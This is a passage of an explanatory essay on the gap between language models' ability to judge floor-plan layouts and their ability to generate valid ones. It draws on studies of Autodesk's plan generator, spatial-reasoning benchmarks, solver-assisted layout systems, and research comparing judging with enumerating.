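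Small faults are also hard to see in pictures. In the 40 by 20 m sample building, an uncovered strip 20 cm wide along one long side has an area of 8 square metres, exactly the 1% that the checker allows. The pictures were 784 pixels wide, so the strip would be about four pixels across at most. A slightly wider gap would make the plan invalid, but a judge could easily miss it.

The study has better evidence of a gap in another comparison, where Gemini judged plans from the team's own small model against plans from five general-purpose models, including Gemini itself. Gemini preferred the small model's plans to those of each general-purpose model on at least 73.8% of the outlines, so it usually chose the small model's plan over its own. Both plans were for the same outline, which removes one of the main problems with the 77.5%. The human evaluators also strongly favoured the small model, so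 the preference wasn't peculiar to Gemini.

Spotting broken plans can't fully explain how often Gemini chose the small model's plans over its own. It must have helped, since two thirds of Gemini's plans for real outlines failed the checks. But even if the small model's plan had been valid every time Gemini's was not, a judge that used validity alone would have chosen the small model on at most 66.7% of the real outlines, and Gemini chose it more often than that. In some pairs, Gemini must have judged by something else, such as better proportions or less serious faults.

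Davidson and colleagues give this as an example of the aesthetic gap, in which a model can prefer a stronger model's work to its own without being able to match it. But the comparison doesn't show that Gemini would have found anything wrong with its plan if it had seen only that plan. A test of this would show Gemini one plan at a time, ask whether it is valid, and compare the answers with the checker's. The team didn't report such a test.

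The team also didn't compare Gemini with other judges. They chose it because it drew the best plans of the five general-purpose models, which makes sense only if models that draw better also judge better. One of the others might well have been a better judge.

### Judging from coordinates

Rodionov and colleagues tested models on furnished rooms described only by coordinates, with no pictures and no ability to run code. They asked 16,000 questions, eight about each of 2,000 rooms. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 1,800 of the rooms (kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms), and the other 200 came from scenes designed by people. A program calculated the correct answers. Most numerical answers had to be within 2% of the correct value, and answers for free floor area had to be within 5%.

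Fifteen models took the test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length before answering, and Qwen3-Coder-480B, which doesn't:

| Question | gpt-oss: AI-written rooms | gpt-oss: human-designed rooms | Qwen3-Coder: AI-written rooms | Qwen3-Coder: human-designed rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are two objects? | 99.4 | 78.5 | 96.7 | 66.0 |
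| At what angle does one lie from the other? | 98.0 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Which objects block the line between two others? | 93.6 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 26.5 |
| Would another object fit? | 88.2 | 85.0 | 78.1 | 70.0 |
| How far can an object slide before it hits something? | 86.2 | 60.5 | 56.4 | 34.0 |
| How much floor is free? | 89.9 | 31.0 | 29.1 | 22.0 |
| Find a clear route between two objects | 62.7 | 33.5 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
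| How large is the biggest empty rectangle? | 40.4 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 2.0 |

The last two questions require the model to find a route or a rectangle, which is closer to designing than to judging, so low scores on them are weak evidence of poor recognition. The question about free floor is more relevant because it needs no search, and a judge would have to do similar arithmetic to tell whether a plan covers its whole footprint.

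On that question, Claude Sonnet 4 got 97.8% right in kitchens and 0.2% in living rooms. Kitchens have few overlaps, so adding up areas as if nothing overlapped causes little error there. But in a living room of 20 square metres, with a 2-square-metre table standing on a 6-square-metre rug, a model that makes this mistake will subtract 8 and answer 12 square metres instead of 14.

The very low scores may also be partly due to an ambiguous question. The answer key seems to count a rug as occupied floor here, although it ignores rugs when looking for the biggest empty rectangle. A model that counted rugs as walkable would answer 18 and be marked wrong. Overlaps alone can't explain Claude's 0.2%, because it got 35% right in the human-designed rooms, which have almost three times as many overlaps as the living rooms.

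The human-designed rooms were harder on every question in the table, mainly because of the shapes of the objects in them. Every object in the AI-written rooms is a rectangle, so its centre is easy to find, but objects in the human-designed rooms can have many corners and stand at any angle. Finding the centre of such a shape takes a long chain of multiplications and additions, and most of the errors about distance and angle came from this arithmetic. Judging apartment buildings with irregular outlines by their coordinates would take similar arithmetic.

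Some models also ran out of tokens before they could answer. The model gpt-oss-120b did so on 28.5% of the questions about free floor in human-designed rooms. Excluding those questions raises its score from 31% to about 43%. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out on nearly all the questions about blocked lines in the same rooms, so its score there provides almost no evidence about its geometric ability.

A further experiment is more worrying for the use of models as judges. The researchers swapped the names of objects, for example calling the bed a chair, but left the coordinates unchanged. gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on how far an object could slide fell from 60.5% to 40%, while its answers about angles hardly changed. The model seems to have relied partly on its associations with beds and chairs. A model judging a floor plan might likewise accept a space as a working corridor because it is labelled "corridor".

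These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do a lot better. The test also has no questions about whether a room is valid as a whole. But it shows that a model can be good at simple measurements and still be unreliable on the calculations needed to judge validity.

### When models produce better than they judge

The best-known argument that the gap can also be the reverse, with models generating better than they understand, is *The Generative AI Paradox* by West and colleagues (2023). They proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They tested this with text and images, having models pick the right answer from several options in some tests and answer questions about something they had just produced in others. The models could outdo people at producing work, but consistently did worse than people on the tests of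 understanding.

The paradox is a comparison with people, so it can hold alongside the ordinary generation-recognition gap. Suppose a model scores 60 for producing and 80 for judging, while people score 50 and 95. The model fits the paradox because it beats people at producing and loses to them at judging. It also has the ordinary gap because it judges better than it produces. The two findings conflict only if a model judges worse than it produces, on comparable items and after allowing for guessing.

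The furnished rooms are only weak evidence that models can produce designs better than they can judge them. About two thirds of the rooms Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote passed an automatic filter for overlapping furniture, blocked doors and similar faults, while most of the standard models failed to work out how much floor was free in the living rooms and bedrooms. These were different models from the one that had written the rooms, however, and measuring the free floor is harder than checking for overlaps. Furnishing a room is also more forgiving than dividing up a building. A model that isn't sure whether a chair will fit can leave space around it or leave it out, whereas the dwellings and corridors of an apartment floor have to fill the outline exactly.

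Davidson and colleagues found a clearer reversal when they taught models a fact and then trained them on a new version of it. When asked for the fact, the models gave the new answer and almost never gave the old one. But they still accepted the old answer, as well as the new one, when asked to check it. The new training texts had never said that the old answer was wrong.

Building codes change in a similar way. A new edition replaces the old one, but plenty of text about the old one stays in circulation. The study didn't test building codes, but if its results with invented facts also apply to them, a model could correctly state the current minimum corridor width and then approve a plan that meets only the previous minimum.

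## Checking a layout is easier than finding one

The simplest explanation for the gap between recognition and generation is that finding a valid layout takes far more work than checking one. On this view, models may know enough about design, but they fail because almost none of the possible plans for a building are valid, and a model that writes coordinates one after another can't try many of them.

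### Counting the plans

The 40 by 20 m sample plan shows how lopsided the two tasks can look. Its outline is a grid of 400 by 200 squares. An upright rectangle on that grid has its sides on two of the 401 vertical lines and two of the 201 horizontal ones, so the number of possible rectangles is

$$\binom{401}{2} \times \binom{201}{2} = 80{,}200 \times 20{,}100 \approx 1.6 \text{ billion}$$

The plan has six spaces. Choosing each one independently from 1.6 billion options gives about $10^{55}$ combinations. A program that tried a billion per second would need more than $10^{38}$ years to try them all.

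Checking one combination takes almost no time. Six rectangles make only 15 pairs to compare. Two upright rectangles don't overlap if one ends before the other begins, either horizontally or vertically. If no pair overlaps and the areas add up to the floor's 80,000 squares, the rectangles must cover the whole floor.

But nobody would look for a plan by trying random rectangles. Six separate rectangles take 24 numbers to describe, and in a real plan most of those numbers are repeats, because neighbouring rooms share walls. The sample plan has two long walls, at 80 and 120, and three short ones, at 160 and 240 in the first band and at 200 in the last. Those five numbers fix everything. Sliding the five walls to every possible position gives

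$$\binom{199}{2} \times \binom{399}{2} \times 399 \approx 6.2 \times 10^{11}$$

plans, and every one of them fills the floor exactly, with no overlaps. In every one, all four dwellings touch both the corridor and the outer wall. The only thing left to decide is whether the sizes are sensible. If the walls have to sit on whole metres, there are about 4.9 million plans, few enough for a laptop to go through them all.

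Six rectangles can also fill the outline in other arrangements, but none needs more than five walls. So $10^{55}$ measures how hard the problem is for someone who ignores shared walls. Architects start from layouts that have worked before, and one of the most common is a corridor down the middle with dwellings on both sides.

### What complexity theory adds

Recipes are not enough when the brief is strict. Suppose the corridor is 40 m long and the client wants eight dwellings, with fixed widths of 13, 12, 11, 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8 m, to fill both sides exactly. Putting 13, 10, 9 and 8 on one side works, since both sides then add up to 40. There are 128 ways to divide eight dwellings between two sides, and each further dwelling doubles the number, so 30 dwellings give more than 500 million.

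Computer scientists call this the partition problem. It is NP-hard, which means that a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. "Quick" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Several packing problems are also NP-hard, including fitting squares of various sizes into a larger square. *Hardness of Packing, Covering and Partitioning Simple Polygons with Unit Squares* (2024) proves that packing identical 2 by 2 squares into an outline drawn on a grid is NP-hard too, though it sounds easier. The problem stays hard even if the outline has no holes and every horizontal or vertical line crosses it in a single stretch. A building with stepped sides and no courtyard could have such an outline.

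Allowing the pieces to rotate can make the problem harder. Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth (2020) showed in *Framework for ∃ℝ-Completeness of Two-Dimensional Packing Problems* that many packing problems are equivalent to finding real roots of polynomials in several variables. Such problems probably lie outside NP, and standard solvers can't handle them without extra assumptions. One such assumption is that the corners lie on a grid. When every corner has whole-number coordinates below 1,024, as in the Autodesk notation, a plan is always quick to check.

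These results are weaker evidence about floor plans than they seem, because they concern the worst cases and typical cases may be easy. The corridor puzzle is NP-hard in general, but the widths of real dwellings are small numbers. On a 10 cm grid, one side of the corridor is only 400 steps long, so a short program can keep a list of the total lengths the dwellings can make, update it as it considers each dwelling, and finish 30 dwellings almost instantly. No one has proved that the worst cases have to be slow either, because P versus NP is still open.

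A floor plan also differs from a packing problem in that its pieces can be resized. Packing is hard partly because the pieces have fixed sizes, whereas the Autodesk briefs didn't even fix the number of dwellings. In practice, as Abrahamsen and colleagues note, people facing hard packing problems use heuristics, methods that usually find a good arrangement but don't guarantee the best one.

### Failures where little search is needed

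Models fail even where an easy method exists, which suggests that the difficulty of searching for a layout is not their main obstacle. The best of the five general-purpose models left gaps or overlaps on about 60% of the simpler, computer-generated outlines, even though the prompt included a sample plan that showed one such method. Any rectangle can be cut into that plan's three bands, with more cuts across the outer two if the dwellings come out too large, and the result meets every geometric rule in the prompt.

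This objection would be stronger if we knew how the models did on plain rectangles. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues don't break the scores down by shape, and some of the computer-generated outlines are L-shaped or have slanting sides. But an L-shape needs only one more step, because it divides into two rectangles.

The Autodesk team's own small model adds to the doubt about the search explanation. Before any training on architects' corrections, it wrote plans straight out, without searching, and passed every check on 90.2% of its first attempts at the computer-generated outlines. Someone who favours the search explanation could reply that the search had happened earlier, when the team's software produced the millions of valid plans the model learned from. The results on real outlines fit that reply. The same model passed only 23.8% of the time on those, less often than Gemini 3.5 Flash. It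 seems to have learned methods that work for familiar shapes but often fail on unfamiliar ones.

Whether a program can repair a flawed layout depends partly on the kind of mistake. While making its training data, the team asked an intermediate version of the small model to fill unfamiliar kinds of outline. The drafts were typically close to valid, but had thin uncovered strips, rooms that ran slightly over the outline or a missing space. A conventional program could often repair them. It deleted spaces outside the outline, trimmed those that crossed it, divided large empty areas among the neighbouring spaces and added dwellings where there was room. It then stretched or merged spaces to close the remaining gaps. The program treated a shared wall as one object, so moving the wall changed both rooms.

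The team kept a repaired plan only if it matched the outline to within 0.1% and still resembled the draft. No core or corridor could lose more than 20% of its area, and no dwelling more than half. About 200,000 plans passed. The team doesn't report how many failed, so we can't tell how often repair worked.

A plan that is wrong by a thin strip looks more like a good arrangement with some wrong numbers than the result of a failed search. We don't know whether the general-purpose models' failures were also near misses, because the published scores only count passes. If most of them were, the remedy would be more careful arithmetic rather than a search through arrangements.

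### Handing the search to a solver

If the search explanation is right, it should help to have the model list the plan's requirements and a solver find a plan that meets them. *Co-Layout*, by Xiang, Bao and colleagues, describes such a system for apartments and other small interiors. The paper, written for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, starts from the observation that language models can plan rooms and furniture in words but can't give precise coordinates without conflicts.

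The user types a request, such as an apartment of about 100 square metres for a family of three. A group of language-model agents expands it into a structured list of rooms and furniture, with sizes and relationships but no coordinates. In the paper's example, the bathroom goes in the north-west corner, the main bedroom in the south-east, and the living room next to the kitchen. The bedroom gets a double bed of 1.8 by 2 m.

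The software then divides the floor into cells and turns the list into an integer program, a set of equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Most of the unknowns are yes-or-no choices. For the cell in column $i$ and row $j$, $p_{ij}$ is 1 if the cell belongs to the corridor, and $x^k_{ij}$ is 1 if it belongs to room $k$. One equation for each cell deals with both of the faults that spoiled most of the plans in the Autodesk test:

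$$p_{ij} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} x^k_{ij} = 1$$

The sum would be 2 if two rooms overlapped in a cell and 0 if the cell belonged to nothing, and the solver can't accept either value.

Keeping the corridor in one piece is harder, so the program treats it like a water pipe. The entrance supplies one unit of water for every corridor cell, each cell uses one unit, and water can flow only through corridor cells. A stretch cut off from the entrance would get no water, so the solver has to rule it out. A living room without walls counts as part of the corridor. Every room must also have at least one unfurnished cell beside the corridor so that people can get in.

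The solver tries to minimize penalties for violating the remaining preferences, such as those against irregular rooms, rooms far from their intended size, long thin rooms and badly placed furniture. The number of possible combinations grows very fast as the grid cells get smaller, so the solver first arranges the rooms on a coarse grid, then uses that arrangement as a starting point for the full problem, with furniture. This shortened the running time on fine grids. Most of the experiments ran on a laptop.

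Xiang and colleagues compared their system with two older ones, Holodeck and AnyHome, which lay out the rooms first and furnish them afterwards. All three designed the same five interiors. The ratings are averages from 64 people, on a scale of 1 to 5:

| System | Overlap between objects (%) | Objects outside their room (%) | Sensible layout | Clear paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 0.82 | 2.33 | 3.12 | 3.06 |
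| AnyHome | 0.00 | 0.04 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Co-Layout | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.23 | 3.41 |

The zeros for Co-Layout follow from its equations, so they mainly confirm that the software works. People found Co-Layout's paths clearer, but they rated its layouts only 0.11 points more sensible than Holodeck's, even though Holodeck's layouts sometimes made people walk through a bedroom to reach the living area. The study also covered only five interiors. It didn't test the same language model writing the coordinates itself, so we can't tell how much the solver added.

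### Sketching first, then completing

The model in *Co-Layout* never draws anything, but in two other systems a model makes a rough drawing that other software then finishes. *Generative Design through Quality-Diversity Data Synthesis and Language Models* (Gaier, Stoddart and colleagues, 2024) describes TileGPT, an earlier Autodesk system that lays out sites for prefabricated apartments on a grid of 25 by 15 tiles. It uses 216 kinds of tile, counting rotations and reflections, and takes its rules about which tiles can be neighbours from five hand-made designs.

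TileGPT uses search twice. Before training, an evolutionary program made random changes to existing designs and looked for good ones across a wide range of features, such as the number of apartments, the size of the largest park and the degree of privacy. This produced 50,000 designs, each with a label like "many units". The team then fine-tuned a small language model on them. Given a new description, the model writes a rough plan tile by tile, using broad categories such as "building core". A constraint solver called Wave Function Collapse then picks the exact tiles. It repeatedly takes the cell with the least uncertainty, chooses a tile for it at random from those still allowed, and removes any options in neighboring cells that no longer fit. If a cell runs out of options, the attempt fails.

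The team tested the system by asking for 100 designs for each of 243 descriptions. They also trained a second model on 50,000 designs made by the solver without the evolutionary search. The solver could complete more of the first model's sketches than the second's in every category, and the completed designs matched their descriptions better in nearly every category. The second model had trouble with large parks, for instance, because random designs rarely contain one.

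This comparison shows that search is useful for making training data. It doesn't show how much the solver helps at the end, because both models used the same one. Splitting the work also meant that the solver placed the walls between apartments, so the first model had relatively little success getting the total number of apartments right.

TileGPT's layouts later became the basis for 95% of the plans in the small Autodesk model's first training set, before the team added rotated copies. That model writes polygons and has no solver to finish its work, so it learns from the results of the earlier search without running one itself. It also avoids TileGPT's main limitation, that every building has to fit a grid of tiles.

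*HouseTune* (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the solver with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. GPT-4o first drafts a plan from a written request, choosing, sizing and placing one room at a time. Its drafts have roughly the right rooms in roughly the right places, but many of the rooms overlap. The diffusion model then turns the draft into a finished plan.

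To train the diffusion model, Zong and colleagues had GPT-4o describe real apartment plans in words, then draft new plans from those descriptions. This gave them 10,000 drafts to pair with real plans. The diffusion model starts mostly from noise but uses the draft as a guide. In the early steps, the software restores the draft after each round to preserve its arrangement.

On a statistical measure of the distance between generated and real plans, where lower is better, the two-stage system scored 7.5, compared with 109.5 for a version that went from text to layout in one stage. The number of changes needed to make the connections between rooms match the reference plan fell from 10.6 to 0.25. But neither measure counts overlaps or gaps, and a diffusion model has no rule that forbids them. The model has learned what real apartments look like and doesn't search for a plan that meets stated constraints.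 Its success is therefore at least as strong evidence that GPT-4o lacked experience of layouts as that it lacked search.

The solver's success is ambiguous too. It would remove overlaps whatever had caused them, because the solver, not the model, computes the coordinates. A more informative experiment would give a model the arrangement of the walls and ask only for the five numbers. If it still produced bad plans, the difficulty of searching for an arrangement couldn't be the reason.

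### The same patterns as prose and as a score

People had trouble turning descriptions of good design into good designs long before language models existed. In 1977, the architect Christopher Alexander and colleagues published *A Pattern Language*, which describes 253 recurring problems in buildings and towns, each with a solution. One solution is to give every room light on two sides, and another is to arrange rooms from most public to most private, which the book calls an "intimacy gradient". Many readers admire the book, but few design buildings with it, and Alexander called this "my biggest failure".

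Bruno Postle has tried to close that distance in two very different ways, the first of which uses a language model. In *LLM and Pattern Language Synthesis*, Postle and Salingaros (2025) picked 65 patterns by hand for a university computing department of about 200 people. They gave Claude 3.7 summaries of the patterns and asked it to describe what the building would be like to use. Claude described a cluster of linked buildings of no more than four storeys, with courtyards, alcoves and window seats. The teaching wings were at most 25 feet (7.6 m) wide and had windows on both sides.

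The account is detailed and mostly faithful to the patterns, partly because Postle and Salingaros had it regenerated whenever it strayed. But it doesn't give the length of the wings or say how they meet at the corners. A description like this can't contain overlapping rooms, because it doesn't specify where the rooms are. Postle and Salingaros acknowledge that their method doesn't yet produce buildable designs, and they didn't ask Claude for a plan, so the study doesn't show that Claude would have failed to draw one.

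Three other models were asked to compare the building with more conventional ones, and all three favoured it. This is very weak evidence of quality, because the first prompt had already stated that certain features of fashionable buildings cause anxiety, and the paper concedes that models assessing a model's work aren't independent judges.

The second approach doesn't use a language model. *Homemaker* (Postle, 2026) describes software that evolves house designs. The software keeps a population of designs for the same plot, changes them at random, combines parts of different designs and discards the weaker ones. A design's fitness is a score for how well it follows selected patterns, multiplied by its floor area and divided by an estimate of the building materials.

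Homemaker stores each building as a series of cuts, each of which divides one room into two at a given ratio. The Autodesk sample plan would take five cuts. The first separates the upper band at 40% of the depth, and the second gives a third of the remaining depth to the corridor. Two more divide the upper band, and one divides the lower band. Changing a ratio moves the wall for the rooms on both sides, so a mutation can't create a gap or an overlap. Cuts like these can't produce some arrangements, such as four rooms spiralling around a fifth, but Postle reports that they can usually represent traditional buildings.

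The result is a three-dimensional model that an architect can open and edit. Postle's paper reports no ratings of the houses by architects or residents, and presents the software as a way to find out whether people would want buildings that score well on Alexander's patterns. The software suits dense sites where the building fills its plot, and doesn't work well for a small house on a large plot.

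The two projects had different aims and building types, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, both start from Alexander's patterns, and only Homemaker, which has a geometric representation, a score and a search, produces a building. Claude could write about patterns that are very hard to measure, such as a staircase that works as a stage, whereas Homemaker can use a pattern only after someone has turned it into a calculation.

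### Rules that are hard to write down

A solver can return any plan that its rules allow. With only the Autodesk checker's rules, it could return the building made of parallel strips, where residents have to walk through one another's homes. *Co-Layout* would reject that plan because it requires access to every room. But none of the constraints that Xiang and colleagues set out requires a bedroom to have an outside wall, and the software adds windows only after the rooms are fixed. An architect would probably not think to state that a bedroom needs a window, because it is so obvious.

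Even when someone has thought of a rule, the formula for it can fail to capture what they meant. To discourage long thin rooms, *Co-Layout* penalizes each room by the difference between its length and its width. A room of 2 by 5 m then gets the same penalty as a hall of 10 by 13 m, although the first is a passage and the second is nearly square. Dividing the length by the width would fix that case, but someone also has to give the solver a number for how much a badly shaped room matters compared with one that is too small.

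Language models can also produce conflicting constraints. Xiang and colleagues report that theirs sometimes do, which makes the plans worse. Such conflicts can be hard to spot because each constraint may look reasonable by itself. For example, no single-storey plan can have five rooms that each share a wall with the other four, though any one of the ten shared walls would be a reasonable request. A solver may be able to show that no plan meets every constraint, but it can't determine which one the client would rather give up.

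## Writing a layout in a single pass

Even with a good arrangement to work from, a model has to write it out one token at a time, without going back to revise. A judge has the easier job of assessing a finished plan. If this difference explains the gap, models should draw better plans when they can reason first, try several times or write in a different order. The first two often help. But small models trained on floor plans write valid ones in a single pass, so writing in a single pass can't be the whole explanation.

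### Forty-eight numbers

The 40 by 20 m sample plan has six spaces with four corners each, and each corner takes two numbers, which makes 48 numbers in all. Suppose a model gets each number right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{48} \approx 0.62$$

If a model gets each number right 98% of the time, the chance that the whole plan is correct is only 38%. In the Autodesk test, the best geometric score among general-purpose models for first attempts at computer-generated outlines was 39.9%. A model could fail that often and still be good at writing individual coordinates. A longer plan, with 200 numbers, would be correct only 13% of the time even at 99% accuracy.

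A judge can also make many mistakes, including in comparing the 15 pairs of spaces, but most of its mistakes don't change its verdict. If a plan has a large hole in the middle, a judge that misreads one corner will still reject it.

The calculation is only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent. The outline is in the prompt and the positions of five walls determine everything else, so only five of the 48 numbers are free choices. The other 43 repeat a position already in the text or the prompt. The plan fails only if a repeated position doesn't match the original. If the model puts the first wall at 140 instead of 160, for example, the core can start at 140 too.

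Early numbers also restrict later ones. The sixth number in the sample plan, 80, sets the depth of the first dwelling and fixes one side of the corridor, although the corridor is the fourth space in the list. Almost any depth leaves a way to finish the plan if the outline is a rectangle, but on an irregular outline the same depth might leave a strip too thin to use, and by then the model can't change the depth.

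Some numerical errors are harmless. If one corner of the core were 2 m out of place along the outer wall, the core would overlap the dwelling by a triangle of 8 square metres, exactly 1% of the floor. The checker probably allows an overlap of that size.

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues trained their small models both with one token per digit and with one token per coordinate, which makes the text shorter. Using one token per coordinate raised the fully trained models' pass@5 on real outlines by about 7 points. This fits the idea that every extra token is another chance to make a mistake, but shorter texts may also be easier to learn from.

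### Judging words and listing them

The most direct evidence on this explanation involves no geometry at all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared two ways of getting the same knowledge out of a model. In the first, the model sees a rule and one candidate $x$, and its verdict is yes if "yes" gets more than half the probability:

$$\hat{m}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_\theta(\text{yes} \mid \text{rule}, x) > \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

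In the second, the model has to list everything that fits the rule. The probability of a list $e_1, \dots, e_k$ is

$$p_\theta(\text{stop} \mid \text{rule}, e_1, \dots, e_k) \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_\theta(e_i \mid \text{rule}, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1})$$

A language model chooses each word based on what it has already written, and it also has to determine when to stop. A floor plan can be produced the same way, with spaces in place of words.

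The main test used 240 lists of 15 English words, each with a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". A program worked out the right answers. In the key comparison, the model saw the whole list in both tasks. One task was to judge every word one by one, and the other was to pick out all the words that fit the rule. A second test did the same with whole numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime".

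The score for both tasks is F1, which is twice the number of correct picks, divided by the number of picks plus the number of right answers. If five words fit the rule and a model lists four words, three of them correctly, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. These are the results for one family of open models, Qwen2.5, with sizes in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

| Size | Words: judging | Words: listing | Words: writing the rule as a program | Numbers: judging | Numbers: listing |
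|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.999 | 0.936 | 0.660 |
| 7 | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| 14 | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.760 |
| 72 | 0.769 | 0.483 | not tested | 1.000 | 0.787 |

Larger models did better at both tasks, but every model scored lower on listing than on judging. In the word tasks, about five of the 15 words fit the rule on average, so a model that listed all 15 would score a little under 0.5, and none of the four models clearly beat that. A model that accepted every word when judging would get the same score, so guessing doesn't explain the gap.

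Rules about spelling are awkward for language models because they read pieces of words rather than individual letters. Rules about numbers avoid this problem. Two of the models judged every number correctly but scored below 0.8 when they had to list the ones that fit.

The gap varies a lot between model families. On the word lists it was 0.34 for Microsoft's Phi-4 but only 0.04 for Mistral 7B. Better prompts raised the 14-billion-parameter model's listing score somewhat, to 0.572 at best. Chen and colleagues also checked whether training models to give short, helpful answers had made them stop too early. It apparently hadn't, because a version of the 7-billion-parameter model without that training scored no better and listed too many words, 8.5 on average.

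### Writing the rule instead of the list

For the control experiment in the table's fourth column, Chen and colleagues asked the models to write a short Python function that returns True for every word that fits the rule, then ran the function on the same lists. The smallest model scored 0.999 with the function, against 0.259 when it wrote out the words. The rule was in the prompt, so the model only had to translate it into code, but the result still shows that knowing a rule is different from writing out what it implies. The Autodesk prompt also stated its main rule, that every point of the floor must belong to exactly one space, and models could presumably have turned that rule into a checker far more reliably than they followed it.

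Another control shows that a single pass isn't always a problem. The models had to go through the list in order and label each word yes or no, in one answer. The largest model scored 0.714, almost the same as when it judged each word separately (0.718). It wrote both the labels and its earlier lists one token at a time, but labelling only requires answering a small question about the next word, while listing requires finding the next word that fits and detecting when there are none left. The 14-billion model gained less, from 0.475 to 0.590, so for smaller models, doing everything in one answer itself lowers the score.

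This suggests that a floor plan's notation could matter a great deal. A list of polygons is more like the free list, because it doesn't require the model to account for each part of the floor. A grid with one label per cell would be more like the labelling task, and it couldn't contain an overlap or an unlabelled gap. The sample plan would take 800 labels at a resolution of 1 m, but 80,000 at 10 cm, which is hardly practical.

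A model can also write how items are placed relative to each other and leave a program to compute the coordinates. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for furniture in *Learning an Interior Layout Policy in a Domain Specific Language Action Space*. Each line of their notation names an item, the wall or earlier item it is placed against, one of 26 kinds of alignment, and a distance. An interpreter then computes the position. They report that their 4-billion-parameter model beat much larger general-purpose models. But their model was trained on the task, while the larger models had seen only a few examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the notation.

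Relations don't prevent every conflict either. A bed placed against one wall can collide with a wardrobe placed against another, even if each line makes sense on its own. Lu and colleagues found that their model could still produce such conflicts after learning the notation, and they added a second stage of training to reduce them.

### From word lists to floor plans

We can't predict the size of the gap on floor plans from its size on word lists, because one difference between the tasks should make floor plans harder and another should make them easier. They should be harder because a wall in the right place for one room may be wrong for the next, whereas whether "glass" has a double letter doesn't depend on any other word. They should be easier because a brief has many acceptable plans and the model needs only one, while a list has to include every word that fits.

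The study's experiments with code are a little closer to design, because the model has to invent its answer instead of choosing from a list. The models either judged whether a given program was correct or wrote a set of tests that should accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. On 164 programming problems, the Qwen2.5 models judged programs with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90, but their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. One set of tests rejected the official solution because the tests required an error message for badly formed input, which the problem didn't mention.

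In most of these failures, the model chose sensible things to test but miscalculated the answers. When Chen and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model's wrong expected results with those of a correct program, the share of usable test sets rose from 21% to 69%. The corrected tests still caught about 95% of the wrong programs. A floor plan with a sensible arrangement and a few wrong coordinates would be a similar failure.

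The study also found that the models were much worse at spotting missing items than wrong ones. When the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reviewed answer keys with planted mistakes in a synonym task, they caught 71% and 86% of the words that didn't belong, but only 10% and 15% of the missing words. A model rereading a floor plan written as coordinates might likewise miss gaps more often than overlaps, because the text lists both overlapping polygons but doesn't list an uncovered strip. The study didn't test this. Unlike a list of synonyms, a floor plan has a known total to check against. If the spaces in the sample plan don't overlap and their areas add up to less than 80,000 grid squares, something is missing, although the total doesn't show where.

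### Reasoning before answering

The main experiments didn't let models reason before they answered. When Chen and colleagues allowed it, the gap on word lists almost disappeared, but the results for tests of code were mixed. The table gives the F1 for judging minus the F1 for producing:

| Task | Model | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | GPT-5.1 | 0.259 | 0.008 |
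| Word lists | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Tests of code | GPT-5.1 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| Tests of code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

With reasoning set to low, GPT-5.1's listing score on the word lists rose from 0.673 to 0.976. A model that can reason can apply the rule to each word in turn and then copy out the ones that passed, which turns most of the listing task into judging. Writing tests for a program has no such shortcut, because the model has to work out what the program should do from a description and some examples. Reasoning helped Opus a lot in writing tests, but it didn't help GPT-5.1, whose tests may have got worse.

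Floor plans probably fall between these two tasks. For a rectangular outline, a model could choose the positions of five walls in its reasoning and then copy them into the polygons. For an irregular outline, it would first have to find an arrangement that works, and there is no short rule for finding one. Reasoning should therefore help most when the arrangement is easy and the main difficulty is keeping track of wall positions.

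The evidence from layouts is indirect. In Rodionov and colleagues' test about furnished rooms, gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length, beat Qwen3-Coder-480B, which doesn't, on every type of question. But the models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

The Autodesk results suggest that reasoning alone isn't enough. Chen and colleagues left Google's Gemini 3 models out of their comparison because the interface doesn't let users turn off reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore probably reasoned before drawing its plans. It did better than the other general-purpose models but still left gaps or overlaps on about 60% of the computer-generated outlines.

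In the Autodesk test, Gemini may also have had more help as a judge than as a designer. The judging prompt required it to write out its reasoning before choosing, while the drawing prompt called for the plan alone. That difference could explain some of the apparent gap between judging and drawing. Running one model on the same outlines with reasoning on and off would be a much better test.

### Trying again

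If invalid plans were just the result of random slips, several attempts should usually produce a valid one. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five passes is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5$$

Gemini 3.5 Flash wasn't the only model to fall short of this on real outlines. Every model in the Autodesk test did:

| Model | One attempt (%) | Five attempts, if all outlines were equally hard (%) | Five attempts, actual (%) |
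|---|---|---|---|
| Autodesk's small model | 78.1 | over 99.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.3 | 87 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.7 | 76 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.9 | 67 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 11.1 | 44 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 23 | 14.5 |

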